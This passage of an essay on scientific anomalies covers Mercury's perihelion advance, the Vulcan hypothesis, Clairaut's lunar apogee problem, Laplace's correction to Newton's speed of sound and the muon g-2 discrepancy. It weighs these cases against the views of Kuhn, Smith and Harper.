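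The philosopher George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, calls this sort of remainder a second-order phenomenon. It can't be observed directly and appears only when astronomers subtract a Newtonian calculation from their observations. He argues that astronomers making these comparisons took the law of gravity for granted and were mainly asking what other forces were at work. On Smith's account, a proposed source had to do more than account for the size of the remainder. It also had to make other differences that astronomers had previously neglected, and observers had to confirm at least some of them. Neptune passed this test easily, since Galle could see it.

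Le Verrier found Mercury's anomaly in transits, the occasions when the planet crosses the face of the Sun and observers can time its entry and exit. Constantin (2011), in *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance*, describes how he used transits from 1661 to 1848. Eight were in November, and for these his theory needed only small corrections. The five in May needed much larger ones, which grew with time. A faster turning of the orbit could explain the pattern, but so could a change in the orbit's eccentricity, and the transits fixed only a combination of the two:

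π′ + 2.72e′ = 0.383 arcseconds per year

Here π′ is the unexplained advance of the perihelion and e′ is the unexplained change in eccentricity. Le Verrier took e′ to be negligible, which gives an advance of 38.3 arcseconds per century. But he got a value of −0.0806 for e′ from part of another data set, 397 positions measured at the Paris Observatory between 1801 and 1842, and that value would raise the advance to 60. Constantin solved 187 of his equations for those positions by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. She got an advance of 42.8, very close to the modern figure. The agreement is probably partly luck, because putting her value for e′, −0.044, into the relation from the transits would give an advance of about 50.

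Le Verrier had better evidence for the existence of the advance than for its exact size. Laskar explains that without the advance, Le Verrier's theory disagreed with some old transit timings by several minutes, and he could not believe that observers as experienced as Lalande and Cassini had made errors that large. Adding the extra 38 arcseconds made the theory fit so well that he no longer doubted the advance. Simon Newcomb, who ran the US Nautical Almanac Office, used better data and obtained 42.95 arcseconds in 1882. He later got 41.24 by combining transits with other observations. In 1915, Einstein still gave the astronomers' figure as 45, plus or minus 5.

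### The planet Vulcan

Le Verrier suggested in his letter to Faye that matter inside Mercury's orbit could cause the advance. A single planet was the obvious candidate after Neptune's discovery, but Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* notes that he at first doubted astronomers could have missed one. He thought a group of small bodies was more likely.

His doubt was reasonable because the planet would have to be fairly large. The closer an inner planet is to the Sun, the less it turns Mercury's orbit, because its pull is harder to distinguish from the Sun's. Halving its distance from the Sun quadruples the mass needed to produce the same effect. Whitmore (2026), in *The Mercury Puzzle*, estimates the required mass as 0.09 Earth masses at 0.25 AU, 0.13 at 0.20 AU and 0.53 at 0.10 AU. Mercury has about 0.055 Earth masses.

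In December 1859 Le Verrier heard from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer who had seen a small black spot cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier visited him without warning, questioned him and examined his instruments. Satisfied, he presented the observation to the Academy on 2 January 1860. The supposed planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, seemed to circle the Sun in just under 20 days at 0.14 AU. Another French astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, objected that he had been studying the Sun from Brazil at the same time with a more powerful telescope and had seen nothing.

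If Lescarbault did see a planet, the size of the spot suggested a mass about one-seventeenth of Mercury's. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) finds that a planet of that mass could not produce the advance on any realistic orbit. Even on the most favorable orbit, Vulcan would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have noticed such a planet in antiquity. At Lescarbault's distance, Whitmore's estimates imply a mass of about 0.27 Earths, or five Mercurys, which is some eighty times what the spot suggested.

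Amateurs sent in more reports, many of them undated or badly timed. Le Verrier adjusted Vulcan's orbit to fit them and announced dates for future transits. When nothing crossed the Sun, he adjusted the orbit again. He died in 1877 still believing in the planet. In Lakatos's terms, each version was theoretically progressive because it predicted new transits, but none of the predictions came true.

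A total eclipse offered a better chance of seeing a planet so close to the Sun, because the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. During the eclipse of 29 July 1878, two respected American observers, James Craig Watson in Wyoming and Lewis Swift near Denver, each reported two unfamiliar objects near the Sun. Watson described one as a "ruddy star", bright enough to see with the naked eye in a dark sky. But after Swift corrected an error in his coordinates, none of his positions matched Watson's. The astronomer C. H. F. Peters argued that both men had seen ordinary stars, and that Watson's method of recording positions on cardboard was imprecise enough to allow such a mistake. Watson remained certain until he died two years later, as Thomas Levenson recounts in *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* (Nautilus, 2016).

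Photography eventually made the searches more convincing. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) lists the eclipse expeditions of 1901, 1905 and 1908 among those made partly to look for Vulcan. After the 1908 expedition, William Wallace Campbell and Charles Dillon Perrine of the Lick Observatory in California declared the observational side of the question closed. Almost half a century after Lescarbault's report, Mercury's advance still had no agreed explanation.

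### Small bodies, the shape of the Sun, and dust

A ring of small bodies could have the necessary mass without containing anything large enough for a telescope to find. But the American astronomer Asaph Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), objected that matter inside Mercury's orbit would disturb the other planets too. Unless the ring lay in exactly the same plane as Mercury's orbit, it would also slowly turn that plane, whose motion astronomers had measured. Any proposed ring therefore had to have a large effect on Mercury's perihelion while barely affecting its orbital plane or the other planets.

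A bulge at the Sun's equator would act on Mercury much like a ring. This explanation required no undiscovered object, and a rotating Sun should bulge a little. Hall rejected it too, because measurements showed the Sun to be almost exactly spherical. Clemence later put the effect of the Sun's shape at about 0.01 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty of 0.02, so the bulge would have to be thousands of times larger to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

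In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed that dust in the inner solar system caused the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. This dust reflects sunlight and produces the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky after dusk or before dawn. Seeliger worked out how the dust would have to be distributed to turn Mercury's orbit without spoiling the agreement for the other planets. He could adjust its density and arrangement, which made a good fit less impressive, but many astronomers took the explanation seriously. The dust also had one advantage over Vulcan, because it was known to exist and only its amount was in question. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys was at first sympathetic to such explanations, but by 1919 he had concluded that dust with enough mass would scatter far more sunlight than the zodiacal light contains.

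### Hall's change to the law of gravity

Hall thought in 1894 that no explanation remained within Newton's theory, and suggested that gravity might not follow an exact inverse-square law. Newton had shown in the *Principia* that if a central force varies as rⁿ, where r is the distance, a body on a nearly circular orbit travels through an angle of 360°/√(3 + n) from one closest approach to the next. With n = −2 the angle is exactly 360°, so the closest approach always occurs in the same direction. Smith explains that Newton worked back from the angle to the exponent, and took the nearly fixed orientation of the planets' orbits as precise evidence for the inverse-square law.

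Suppose now that the exponent is 2 + d instead of 2, where d is very small. The angle, in radians, becomes

2π/√(1 − d) ≈ 2π(1 + d/2) = 2π + πd

so the orbit turns by πd radians per revolution. Mercury's case then takes three steps:

1. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions in a century, so 43 arcseconds per century is 0.1036 arcseconds per revolution.
2. One radian is 206,265 arcseconds, so this is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians.
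3. Dividing by π gives d ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Hall therefore proposed an exponent of 2.00000016. He showed that this would not change the tilt of Mercury's orbit, an advantage over a ring or a bulging Sun, and would hardly alter the planet's period. He said that astronomers still had to compare the new law with other observations, and he wanted the anomaly confirmed by a method that did not depend on transits.

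Hall had remarked that a fault in Newton's law would probably show up first in fast-moving bodies such as Mercury and the Moon, but the Moon's motion contradicted his proposal. The angle πd does not depend on the size of the orbit, so the Moon's ellipse should also turn by an extra 0.1037 arcseconds per revolution, or nearly 140 arcseconds over the roughly 1,337 revolutions the Moon completes in a century. By 1903, the British-born mathematician Ernest Brown had calculated the motion of the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth, accurately enough to rule out an extra turn of that size.

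Berche and Medina write that Hall's exponent also spoiled the results for the other planets. The data of the time don't seem to support so strong a claim. Hall's law implies an extra advance of about 10 arcseconds per century for the Earth and between 5 and 6 for Mars. In 1915 Einstein quoted unexplained advances of 11 for the Earth and 9 for Mars, though both figures were very uncertain.

Hall's proposal belongs with the fourth kind of repair because it changes a basic law, but it involves no new idea about what gravity is. *When effective theories predict* (2011) imagines two nineteenth-century physicists who go further in this direction, treating Newton's law as the leading part of a more complete one and adding small correction terms chosen to match Mercury's advance. The essay suggests that they might even have estimated the advance's rough size beforehand from the natural size of such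 terms. The advance alone therefore did not force anyone to accept curved space and time, since a physicist could have accounted for it with a corrected force law, though that law would have contained a number with no deeper explanation.

### Einstein's calculation

Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905 allows no influence to travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance. Levenson emphasizes that this conflict, not Mercury, led Einstein to look for a new account of gravity. But Einstein took an early interest in the problem of Mercury's orbit, which *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* traces to a letter he wrote to a friend in 1907.

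A theory could be relativistic and still give the wrong answer. According to a review that Berche and Medina quote, Henri Poincaré, Lorentz and others found between 1906 and 1911 that special relativity accounts for only a sixth of the anomaly, or about 7 arcseconds. A theory of gravity that Gunnar Nordström proposed in 1912 gives about the same amount in the wrong direction. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out the prediction of the draft theory that Einstein had developed with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. They got 18 arcseconds, according to Janssen and Renn's *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021). Einstein kept working with the draft theory anyway, as Newtonians had kept working with theirs for over fifty years despite the same anomaly.

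He abandoned the theory in the autumn of 1915 and returned to equations that keep the same form in any system of coordinates. On 18 November he presented *Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (1915) to the Prussian Academy in Berlin. He could do the calculation within days because he already had the methods from his work with Besso. He didn't present the final equations of general relativity until a week later, when he had completed them. The result still held because, as MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* explains, the last change to the equations affected only regions that contain matter, and Mercury moves through the nearly empty space around the Sun.

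The effect is easiest to see in a modern version of the argument. Let u = 1/r be the inverse of Mercury's distance from the Sun, φ its angle around the Sun, and h its angular momentum per unit of mass, which stays constant. Newton's theory gives

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h²

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. The solution repeats every 2π radians, so Mercury returns to its perihelion in the same direction each time. General relativity adds one term:

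d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

where c is the speed of light. The extra term acts like an additional pull towards the Sun that falls off with the fourth power of the distance. It is tiny, but it changes the angle over which the distance repeats from 2π to about 2π/√(1 − 6GM/c²p). The difference is the advance per orbit:

Δφ = 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

For the Sun, GM/c² is a length of about 1.477 kilometres. Dividing that by 55.46 million kilometres and multiplying by 6π gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Over 415 orbits this adds up to 43 arcseconds.

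Einstein's formula uses the size and shape of Mercury's orbit, the strength of the Sun's pull, and the speed of light, all of which were already known from other measurements. He had nothing left to adjust, whereas Le Verrier could choose a mass and an orbit for Vulcan, Seeliger could choose the density of his dust, and Hall picked his exponent to fit.

The formula did less well for the other planets at first. It gives about 4 arcseconds per century for the Earth and 1 for Mars, whereas astronomers had assigned them 11 and 9. Hall's law fit those figures better. Einstein replied that the figures deserved little weight, because both orbits are closer to circles than Mercury's, and the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit is harder to locate. Later measurements showed that he was right, although people also make this sort of defence when they want to save a theory from unfavourable data.

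For Mercury, the agreement has improved. Clemence's remainder of 42.56 ± 0.94 arcseconds per century is consistent with the relativistic value, which later calculations put at 42.98. Whitmore simulated 500 years of motion for Mercury and four other planets and obtained an advance of 524.7 arcseconds per century under Newton's laws and 567.6 with relativity included. In *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft* (2017), Ryan Park and colleagues used radio signals from a NASA probe orbiting Mercury to measure the total advance, excluding the effect of the precession of Earth's axis. They found 575.3100 ± 0.0015 arcseconds per century, an uncertainty more than 400 times smaller than that in Clemence's figures.

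### What part the anomaly played

Mercury's anomaly took 56 years to explain, from Le Verrier's letter of September 1859 to Einstein's lecture of November 1915, more than twice as long as the 25 years for Uranus. Researchers did not get steadily closer to the answer during that time. The searches for Vulcan contributed nothing to general relativity, and a physicist in 1900 who studied only Mercury would have had little reason to think about the speed of light or the geometry of space.

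Einstein used Mercury's orbit to test his theory of gravity. His 1913 draft failed the test, but his 1915 version passed, and Levenson writes that Einstein told friends he felt his heart shudder when the numbers came out right. In a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld later that November, Einstein listed the earlier result of 18 arcseconds as one of three reasons he had lost confidence in the draft. So the anomaly probably helped him decide which equations to keep, although it wasn't why he started looking for them.

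This complicates the credit that general relativity should get for explaining a fact that everyone already knew. The theory meets Zahar's criterion, because its core was not designed to explain that fact. But if the November equations had given 18 arcseconds again, Einstein might have kept revising them. Still, he had little freedom to tailor the theory to fit. His equations had to satisfy strict mathematical conditions and agree with Newton's theory for weak gravity and slow motion, and he could not have corrected the advance by changing one number. General relativity also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the amount a simple Newtonian argument gives, and British expeditions found evidence for this at the eclipse of May 1919. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* reports that this result counted for more than Mercury in early debates about the theory, and that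 a few determined critics went on promoting Vulcan.

Kuhn considered the change from Newton to Einstein a full revolution. He held that rival paradigms disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them, so the standards of the old paradigm cannot settle the choice between them. William Harper (2007), in *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein*, argues that Newton's standards can settle this one. He thinks Newton required more of a successful theory than correct predictions. Researchers should also be able to measure its parameters accurately from phenomena, and should accept its claims as guides to further work until phenomena give them reason to revise. Newton's fourth rule of reasoning likewise requires researchers to regard a law drawn from phenomena as exactly or very nearly true until other phenomena make it more exact or liable to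 exceptions.

Hall's exponent shows how demanding this standard is. Measured from Mercury's orbit, the exponent is 2.00000016, but the Moon's orbit gives a value much closer to 2. A law that needs different exponents for different bodies fails Newton's test, even if each exponent fits its own body perfectly. General relativity needs no special adjustment for Mercury and agrees with Newton's theory closely enough elsewhere to keep that theory's successes, so it was the better theory by Newton's own standards. Harper adds that those standards still applied when Mercury's perihelion later posed a problem for general relativity. In 1967 Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun was flattened enough to cause roughly 3 arcseconds of the advance, which would have left Einstein's prediction too high. Physicists treated this as a serious challenge, and later measurements found a much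 smaller flattening.

Harper's argument about standards is stronger than Kuhn's. Newtonian astronomers and relativists agreed on what needed explaining, measured it in the same units and could see that 43 arcseconds per century was the right answer and 18 was not. Kuhn is more convincing about the years before 1915. Newton's fourth rule lets an exception limit a law, but it sets no deadline for deciding that a discrepancy is a true exception and not caused by undiscovered matter. Astronomers could follow the rule and keep looking for that matter, as most did until a better theory was available.

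Smith argues that astronomers had learned more from two centuries of strict tests than the quick fall of Newton's law might suggest, because the evidence never consisted mainly of correct predictions. Astronomers took the law to be exact, looked for discrepancies, found physical causes for them, included those causes in the next calculation and then looked for smaller discrepancies. This procedure could fail even though it assumed the law it was testing, since nothing guaranteed that every discrepancy would have a cause that observers could confirm independently. It did fail with Mercury, and astronomers knew the size of the discrepancy to within a few arcseconds per century because the rest of the procedure had worked so well.

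The causes that astronomers had already confirmed also survived the change of theory. Venus still turns Mercury's orbit by about 278 arcseconds per century and Jupiter by about 154, and physicists add Einstein's 43 to the Newtonian total without redoing it. Berche and Medina find that treating the planets' own pull relativistically would not add another correction large enough to spoil the agreement, a point that textbooks usually leave out. Smith concludes that these details about what affects what in the solar system have the strongest claim to be knowledge, stronger than that of the law astronomers used to find them. He also counts Newton's law as knowledge, as an approximation that holds over a limited range and was accurate enough there to reveal the details.

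## The Moon's apogee, the speed of sound and the muon

The motion of the Moon's apogee and the speed of sound disagreed with Newtonian predictions, as the orbits of Uranus and Mercury did, but physicists explained them without a new object or law. They corrected the calculation or an assumption behind it. The magnetism of the muon, a short-lived heavy relative of the electron, seems to be a similar case, although physicists still disagree about some of the data.

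### Clairaut's change to the law of gravity

The apogee, the point of the Moon's orbit farthest from the Earth, moves around the Earth by about 40° a year and completes a circuit in just under nine years. Newton could account for only half of this motion. IMCCE's *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022) gives the theoretical figure as 1°31′28″ per revolution of the Moon. The observed figure is a little over 3°. At the theoretical rate, a circuit would take about 18 years.

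By 1747 Clairaut, Leonhard Euler in Berlin and Jean le Rond d'Alembert in Paris had better mathematical methods than Newton's, and all three still got half the observed motion. Clairaut blamed the law. On 15 November, at a public meeting of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, he proposed adding a second term to it. Bodenmann (2010), in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*, prints this as an inverse-cube term. But *The first-order orbital equation* (2025) quotes Clairaut's own description of a term divided by the "square square" of the distance, which means the fourth power:

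F ∝ 1/r² + k/r⁴

The extra term would matter at the Moon's distance from the Earth and almost vanish at the planets' distances from the Sun. Clairaut meant the new law to hold everywhere, with Newton's as a special case. The naturalist Buffon attacked it anyway, arguing on metaphysical grounds that the inverse-square law was sacred.

Euler agreed that Newton's law failed for the Moon, and claimed to have noticed this first. But he objected that Clairaut's extra term would be too large for Mercury, which is close to the Sun. A rough modern estimate bears him out, if k is the same for every attracting body:

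1. The missing motion is about 1.52° per revolution, or 0.42 percent of a full turn. To produce it, the extra term must be about 0.42 percent of the Earth's pull at the Moon's distance.
2. Mercury is about 150 times as far from the Sun as the Moon is from the Earth. The extra term shrinks relative to the main one as 1/r², so at Mercury it is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ of the Sun's pull.
3. Mercury's perihelion would then advance by that fraction of a turn in each orbit, or about 0.24 arcseconds. Over 415 orbits this comes to 100 arcseconds per century.

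That is more than twice the excess that general relativity later explained. Hall's law of 1894 fitted Mercury but not the Moon, and Clairaut's had the opposite problem.

D'Alembert kept the inverse-square law because it had accounted well for other irregularities in the Moon's motion, according to *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015). He suggested that a second force, perhaps magnetic, was acting on the Moon.

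On 17 May 1749 Clairaut told the Academy that he could reconcile the Moon's motion with Newton's law after all. He had already left sealed copies of the result in London and Paris, so that nobody could claim to have corrected him. D'Alembert withdrew his own explanation the same day. Euler could not get Clairaut to reveal his method, so he persuaded the academy in St Petersburg to make the Moon's motion its prize question for 1750, with himself as one of the judges. Clairaut's entry reached him in February 1751. Euler spent all of March checking the calculations, and they convinced him.

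### Why the neglected terms were large

Nobody has a simple exact formula for the motion of a Moon that both the Earth and the Sun attract. Mathematicians approximate it with a series of corrections, which they expect to get smaller quickly. The corrections depend on m, the length of the month divided by the length of the year, which is about 0.0748. In its later form, which Delaunay published in 1867, the series for the apogee's motion begins

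(3/4)m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + (265493/2048)m⁵ + …

as a fraction of a turn for each revolution of the Moon. Each power of m is about 13 times smaller than the one before, but the numbers in front of them grow rapidly. *Historical note* identifies this slow convergence as the source of the trouble. Adding the terms one at a time gives:

| Terms included | Degrees per revolution | Years per circuit |
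|---|---|---|
| m² | 1.51 | 17.8 |
| up to m³ | 2.57 | 10.5 |
| up to m⁴ | 2.93 | 9.2 |
| up to m⁵ | 3.04 | 8.9 |

The second term is 70 percent as large as the first. Stopping after the first term gives the troubling 18-year circuit.

The terms are large because the Sun's pull distorts the Moon's orbit, and the distorted orbit changes the effect of the Sun's pull. The first approximation leaves out this feedback. One part of the disturbance repeats every 31.8 days, fairly close to the 27.6 days the Moon takes to go from one perigee to the next. The orbit therefore responds more strongly than the size of the force would suggest, as a swing goes higher when pushed at close to its natural rhythm. According to *Teorie lunari, effemeridi e sistemi di coordinate* (2012), Clairaut's first attempt reproduced Newton's result, and he then realized he needed a better approximation for the Moon's distance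 from the Earth.

It was hard to suspect that the shortcut was wrong by half for the apogee, because it had worked well for the Moon's nodes, the two points where the Moon's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The nodes also move slowly, and the series for their motion starts with a term of the same size, (3/4)m². But the next term is only (9/32)m³, so the first term alone gives their motion to within 5 percent.

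### Newton's speed of sound

Newton also calculated the speed of sound in the *Principia*, from the pressure and density of air, and got 968 English feet per second. Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, notes that this was a reasonable value in 1687, when measurements varied widely. Newton's own experiments with echoes put the speed between 920 and 1,085. But people later timed the delay between the flash and bang of distant guns, and in 1708 William Derham published a figure of 1,142. Newton's revised calculation for the second edition gave 979, about 14 percent below Derham's figure.

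Newton proposed that particles of air take up a tenth of the distance along any line, and that sound crosses them instantly. This raised his calculated speed of sound to 1,088 feet per second. He then supposed that water vapour raised it again, to 1,142, exactly the measured value. His biographer Richard Westfall called the correction for the size of the particles "nothing short of deliberate fraud" (quoted in Acoustics Today, 2009). Newton had no independent evidence for the size of the particles.

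Later mathematicians rejected Newton's explanation but could not find a better one. In 1727 Euler thought he had a correction that worked. By 1759, however, his best value was 894 feet per second, and he admitted that nobody knew why the measured speed was higher. That same year Joseph-Louis Lagrange dropped Newton's assumption that particles of air swing back and forth like a pendulum, but still got the same speed. He concluded that real experiments were too complicated to match pure analysis exactly.

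The faulty assumption was that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave passes through it. The speed of sound u depends on how sharply the pressure p rises when the density ρ increases:

u² = dp/dρ

At constant temperature pressure is proportional to density, so a 1 percent compression raises the pressure by 1 percent and u = √(p/ρ), which is Newton's result. But compression heats air. A sound wave compresses and releases it too quickly for the heat to escape, and the warmer air pushes back harder. Pressure is then proportional to ρ^γ, where γ is about 1.4, so the same compression raises the pressure by 1.4 percent and

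u = √(γp/ρ)

Here γ is the ratio of two specific heats, the heat needed to warm a quantity of air by one degree while it expands at constant pressure divided by the smaller amount needed at constant volume. At 0 °C and normal pressure, p is 101,325 newtons per square metre and ρ is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, so Newton's formula gives 280 metres per second. Multiplying by √1.4, or 1.183, gives 331 metres per second, which agrees with modern measurements.

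### Laplace's correct explanation and wrong number

Pierre-Simon Laplace had this explanation by 1802, when he asked the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate it. No one had measured how much air heats up when compressed, so Biot could only calculate how much heating the explanation required.

Laplace published a test in December 1816. Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, used measurements by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, who had found that air at 36 percent higher pressure gave off 24 percent more heat as it cooled. Through an argument about how air stores heat, he took the ratio of the specific heats to be 0.36/0.24, or 1.5. The next table applies several values of the ratio to his figure for Newton's speed at 6 °C:

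| Ratio of specific heats | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 1 (Newton, no heating) | 282.4 |
| 1.3748 (Gay-Lussac and Welter, 1822) | 331.1 |
| 1.40 (modern value) | 334.2 |
| 1.4254 (value implied by the French measurements of 1738) | 337.2 |
| 1.5 (Laplace, 1816) | 345.9 |

Laplace thought that experimental error might explain the difference between his result and the measured 337.18. But the heat measurement was wrong, and Finn notes that Delaroche and Bérard should have found an increase of 36 percent, not 24. With the correct figure, Laplace's argument would have given a ratio of exactly 1 and left Newton's calculated speed unchanged, so accurate data would have seemed to refute a correct explanation.

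In 1823 Laplace switched to a ratio that Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and J. J. Welter had obtained more directly, and his calculated speed of sound came within 1 percent of a new measurement. Opponents proposed alternatives into the 1850s. Laplace had tied his explanation to several changing theories of caloric, the fluid that many physicists then identified with heat. Some critics also doubted that a sound wave moves too quickly for heat to leak away. James Joule's work on heat supported Laplace in 1847, and William Rankine and George Stokes restated the argument without caloric in 1851. By then physicists had begun to replace the caloric theory of heat, but they had not changed Newton's mechanics, the theory that had seemed to fail.

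Laplace's paper of 1816 came 129 years after Newton's calculation and 108 years after Derham's publication in 1708, when the disagreement became clear. Both delays are far longer than the 56 years for Mercury, so the age of an anomaly is a poor guide to whether it needs a new theory.

### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon has about 207 times the electron's mass and acts like a tiny magnet. Its g-factor relates the strength of that magnet to its spin. Paul Dirac's theory gave a value of exactly 2 for particles of this kind. But the muon constantly interacts with virtual particles, brief disturbances in the surrounding quantum fields, which make g slightly larger. Physicists measure the excess as

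a = (g − 2)/2

The largest correction, which Julian Schwinger calculated for the electron, adds 0.00116 to a. In principle every kind of particle contributes to a, including any not yet discovered, so a discrepancy between its measured and predicted values could be evidence against the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and all the forces except gravity. In most theories a heavy unknown particle would affect the muon's value about 43,000 times as much as the electron's.

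Experimenters measure a by sending muons round a magnetic ring. If g were exactly 2, a muon's spin would turn at the same rate as its direction of travel. The spin actually turns slightly faster, and the difference is proportional to a. At Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, the difference is about 229,000 turns per second. Experimenters detect it as a regular variation in the particles that decaying muons give off.

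In February 2001, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York reported a value 2.6 standard deviations above the prediction. A standard deviation is the typical size of the expected error, and particle physicists usually ask for five before claiming a discovery. The same year, Andrzej Czarnecki and William Marciano called the result a "harbinger" of new physics in the title of a paper. Later that year, theorists found a wrong sign in one small part of the prediction, and correcting it reduced the gap to about 1.6 standard deviations. Better measurements and calculations then increased it to around 3.5.

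Fermilab repeated the experiment with the same method and many improvements. Its first result, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's. Together the two were 4.2 standard deviations above the prediction in Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues (2020), *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, the review that theorists had agreed on. Four years later the gap was gone. The values below are in units of 10⁻¹¹:

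| | Measured | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 251 ± 59 |
| 2025 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38.5 ± 64 |

The 2025 measurement is the world average after Fermilab's final result, announced in June in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025). The prediction is from the updated theory review, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025). The measured value rose by about 10 units and the prediction by 223. The final measurement is nearly six standard deviations above the 2020 prediction.

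Most of the change came from hadronic vacuum polarization, in which a virtual photon briefly turns into quarks and antiquarks. It supplies only about 0.006 percent of a but most of the uncertainty in the prediction. Ordinary series approximations fail here because the strong force between quarks is too strong at low energies. The 2020 review therefore took this contribution from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles. From the rate at which such collisions produce hadrons, particles made of quarks, theorists can calculate

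a(hadronic) = (α²/3π²) ∫ K(s) R(s) ds/s

where α is the strength of electromagnetism, s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the rate of hadron production relative to that of muon pairs, and K(s) is a known function that gives low energies the most weight. This method gave 6,931 ± 40 units.

Lattice calculations start from the theory of the strong force. Physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, simulate the quark and gluon fields on a supercomputer, and repeat the simulation on finer grids to estimate the result at zero spacing. In 2021 the BMW collaboration published a lattice value of 7,075 ± 55 in *Nature*, on the day Fermilab announced its first result. This value alone removed more than half of the gap. Other groups later obtained compatible results, and the 2025 review adopted a lattice average of 7,132 ± 61.

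### Which muon data are wrong

Another reason the theorists abandoned the collision data in 2025 was that the experiments disagreed. In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk reported a higher rate than earlier experiments had for the most important process, the production of two pions. CMD-3's data bring the prediction close to the measured value of a, but the older data do not. The theorists considered the disagreement too large for a meaningful average.

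A calculation published in 2026 made the lattice result more precise but did not explain the older data. According to a Jülich press release, *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026), it combines lattice simulations with selected collision data, and its prediction is within 0.5 standard deviations of experiment. It reduces the uncertainty by a factor of 1.6, to 0.48 percent, or about 34 units, which is still more than twice the experimental uncertainty.

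In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a smaller correction that depends on the same physics. Their value of −101.57 ± 0.60 units is 1.4 standard deviations below the one in the 2025 review and 4.6 standard deviations from the value based on collision data without CMD-3. The correction is too small to bring back the old gap, but the disagreement with the older experiments is unlikely to be due to chance.

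New collision results may help. Zhang (2026), in *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via $e^+e^-$ measurements*, presents a preliminary analysis of all the data from BABAR, an experiment at Stanford. The analysis is largely independent of BABAR's 2009 result. Zhang also expects new measurements from four other experiments. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) is a fair summary of the situation. If the older collision data prove correct, the lattice groups must share an error and the gap will return. That seems unlikely because the groups use different kinds of grid. The case for a resolution within the Standard Model is therefore strong, but it will remain incomplete until someone finds the fault in the older data.

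Fermilab also had to correct its analysis of earlier runs. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes three corrections, one of them for a sign error. The corrections shifted the earlier results by at most 98 parts per billion, or about 11 units, so the measurement was not the main cause of the gap.

### Kuhn's argument for patience

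In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn includes the Moon, the speed of sound and Mercury among his examples of anomalies that caused no crisis. He writes that for sixty years after Newton's calculation, the predicted motion of the Moon's perigee (which turns with the apogee) remained half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law, but nobody took these proposals very seriously, and Clairaut's calculation justified this patience.

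Kuhn's account of the Moon is wrong about the 1740s. Clairaut was one of the best mathematicians in Europe, and he presented his new law to the Academy in public. Euler also thought that Newton's law needed correcting, until he saw Clairaut's new work. Whewell, whose history Kuhn cites for this episode, wrote that the discrepancy had caused "so much disquietude" that Clairaut suggested changing the law. In April 1750, after Clairaut's retraction, the mathematician Patrick Murdocke complained that people still regarded Newton's propositions on the motion of apsides as mathematical fictions.

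Whewell also says that Clairaut found his mistake only while working out the consequences of the modified law. If so, the proposal that Kuhn dismisses led to the solution. Clairaut needed to know exactly how much motion Newton's law left unexplained before he could set the size of his extra term, so he had a reason to improve the approximation.

The speed of sound fits Kuhn's argument better, since Euler and Lagrange treated it as an unsolved problem and did not propose new laws of motion. Kuhn writes that experiments on heat, done for a very different purpose, unexpectedly resolved it. He is right about their purpose, because the French Academy had offered a prize for measuring the specific heats of gases, and Finn finds no sign that the speed of sound prompted it. But Laplace had explained the discrepancy at least nine years before the Academy proposed the prize. He was looking for experiments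 to confirm his explanation, and the first ones he used were wrong.

No amount of patient work within Newton's theory could have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Kuhn knew this, and his main point is only that an anomaly need not cause a crisis. The three cases support that point, but they give less support to waiting as a policy, because Clairaut and Laplace solved their problems by questioning particular steps in the calculation.

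## Galaxy rotation, an anomaly whose kind is still disputed

Stars and gas in the outer parts of spiral galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most physicists think unseen matter supplies the extra pull, but some think the law of gravity changes at very low accelerations. The dispute is still unsettled, so it can show whether researchers can tell, before an anomaly is resolved, if it needs a new theory.

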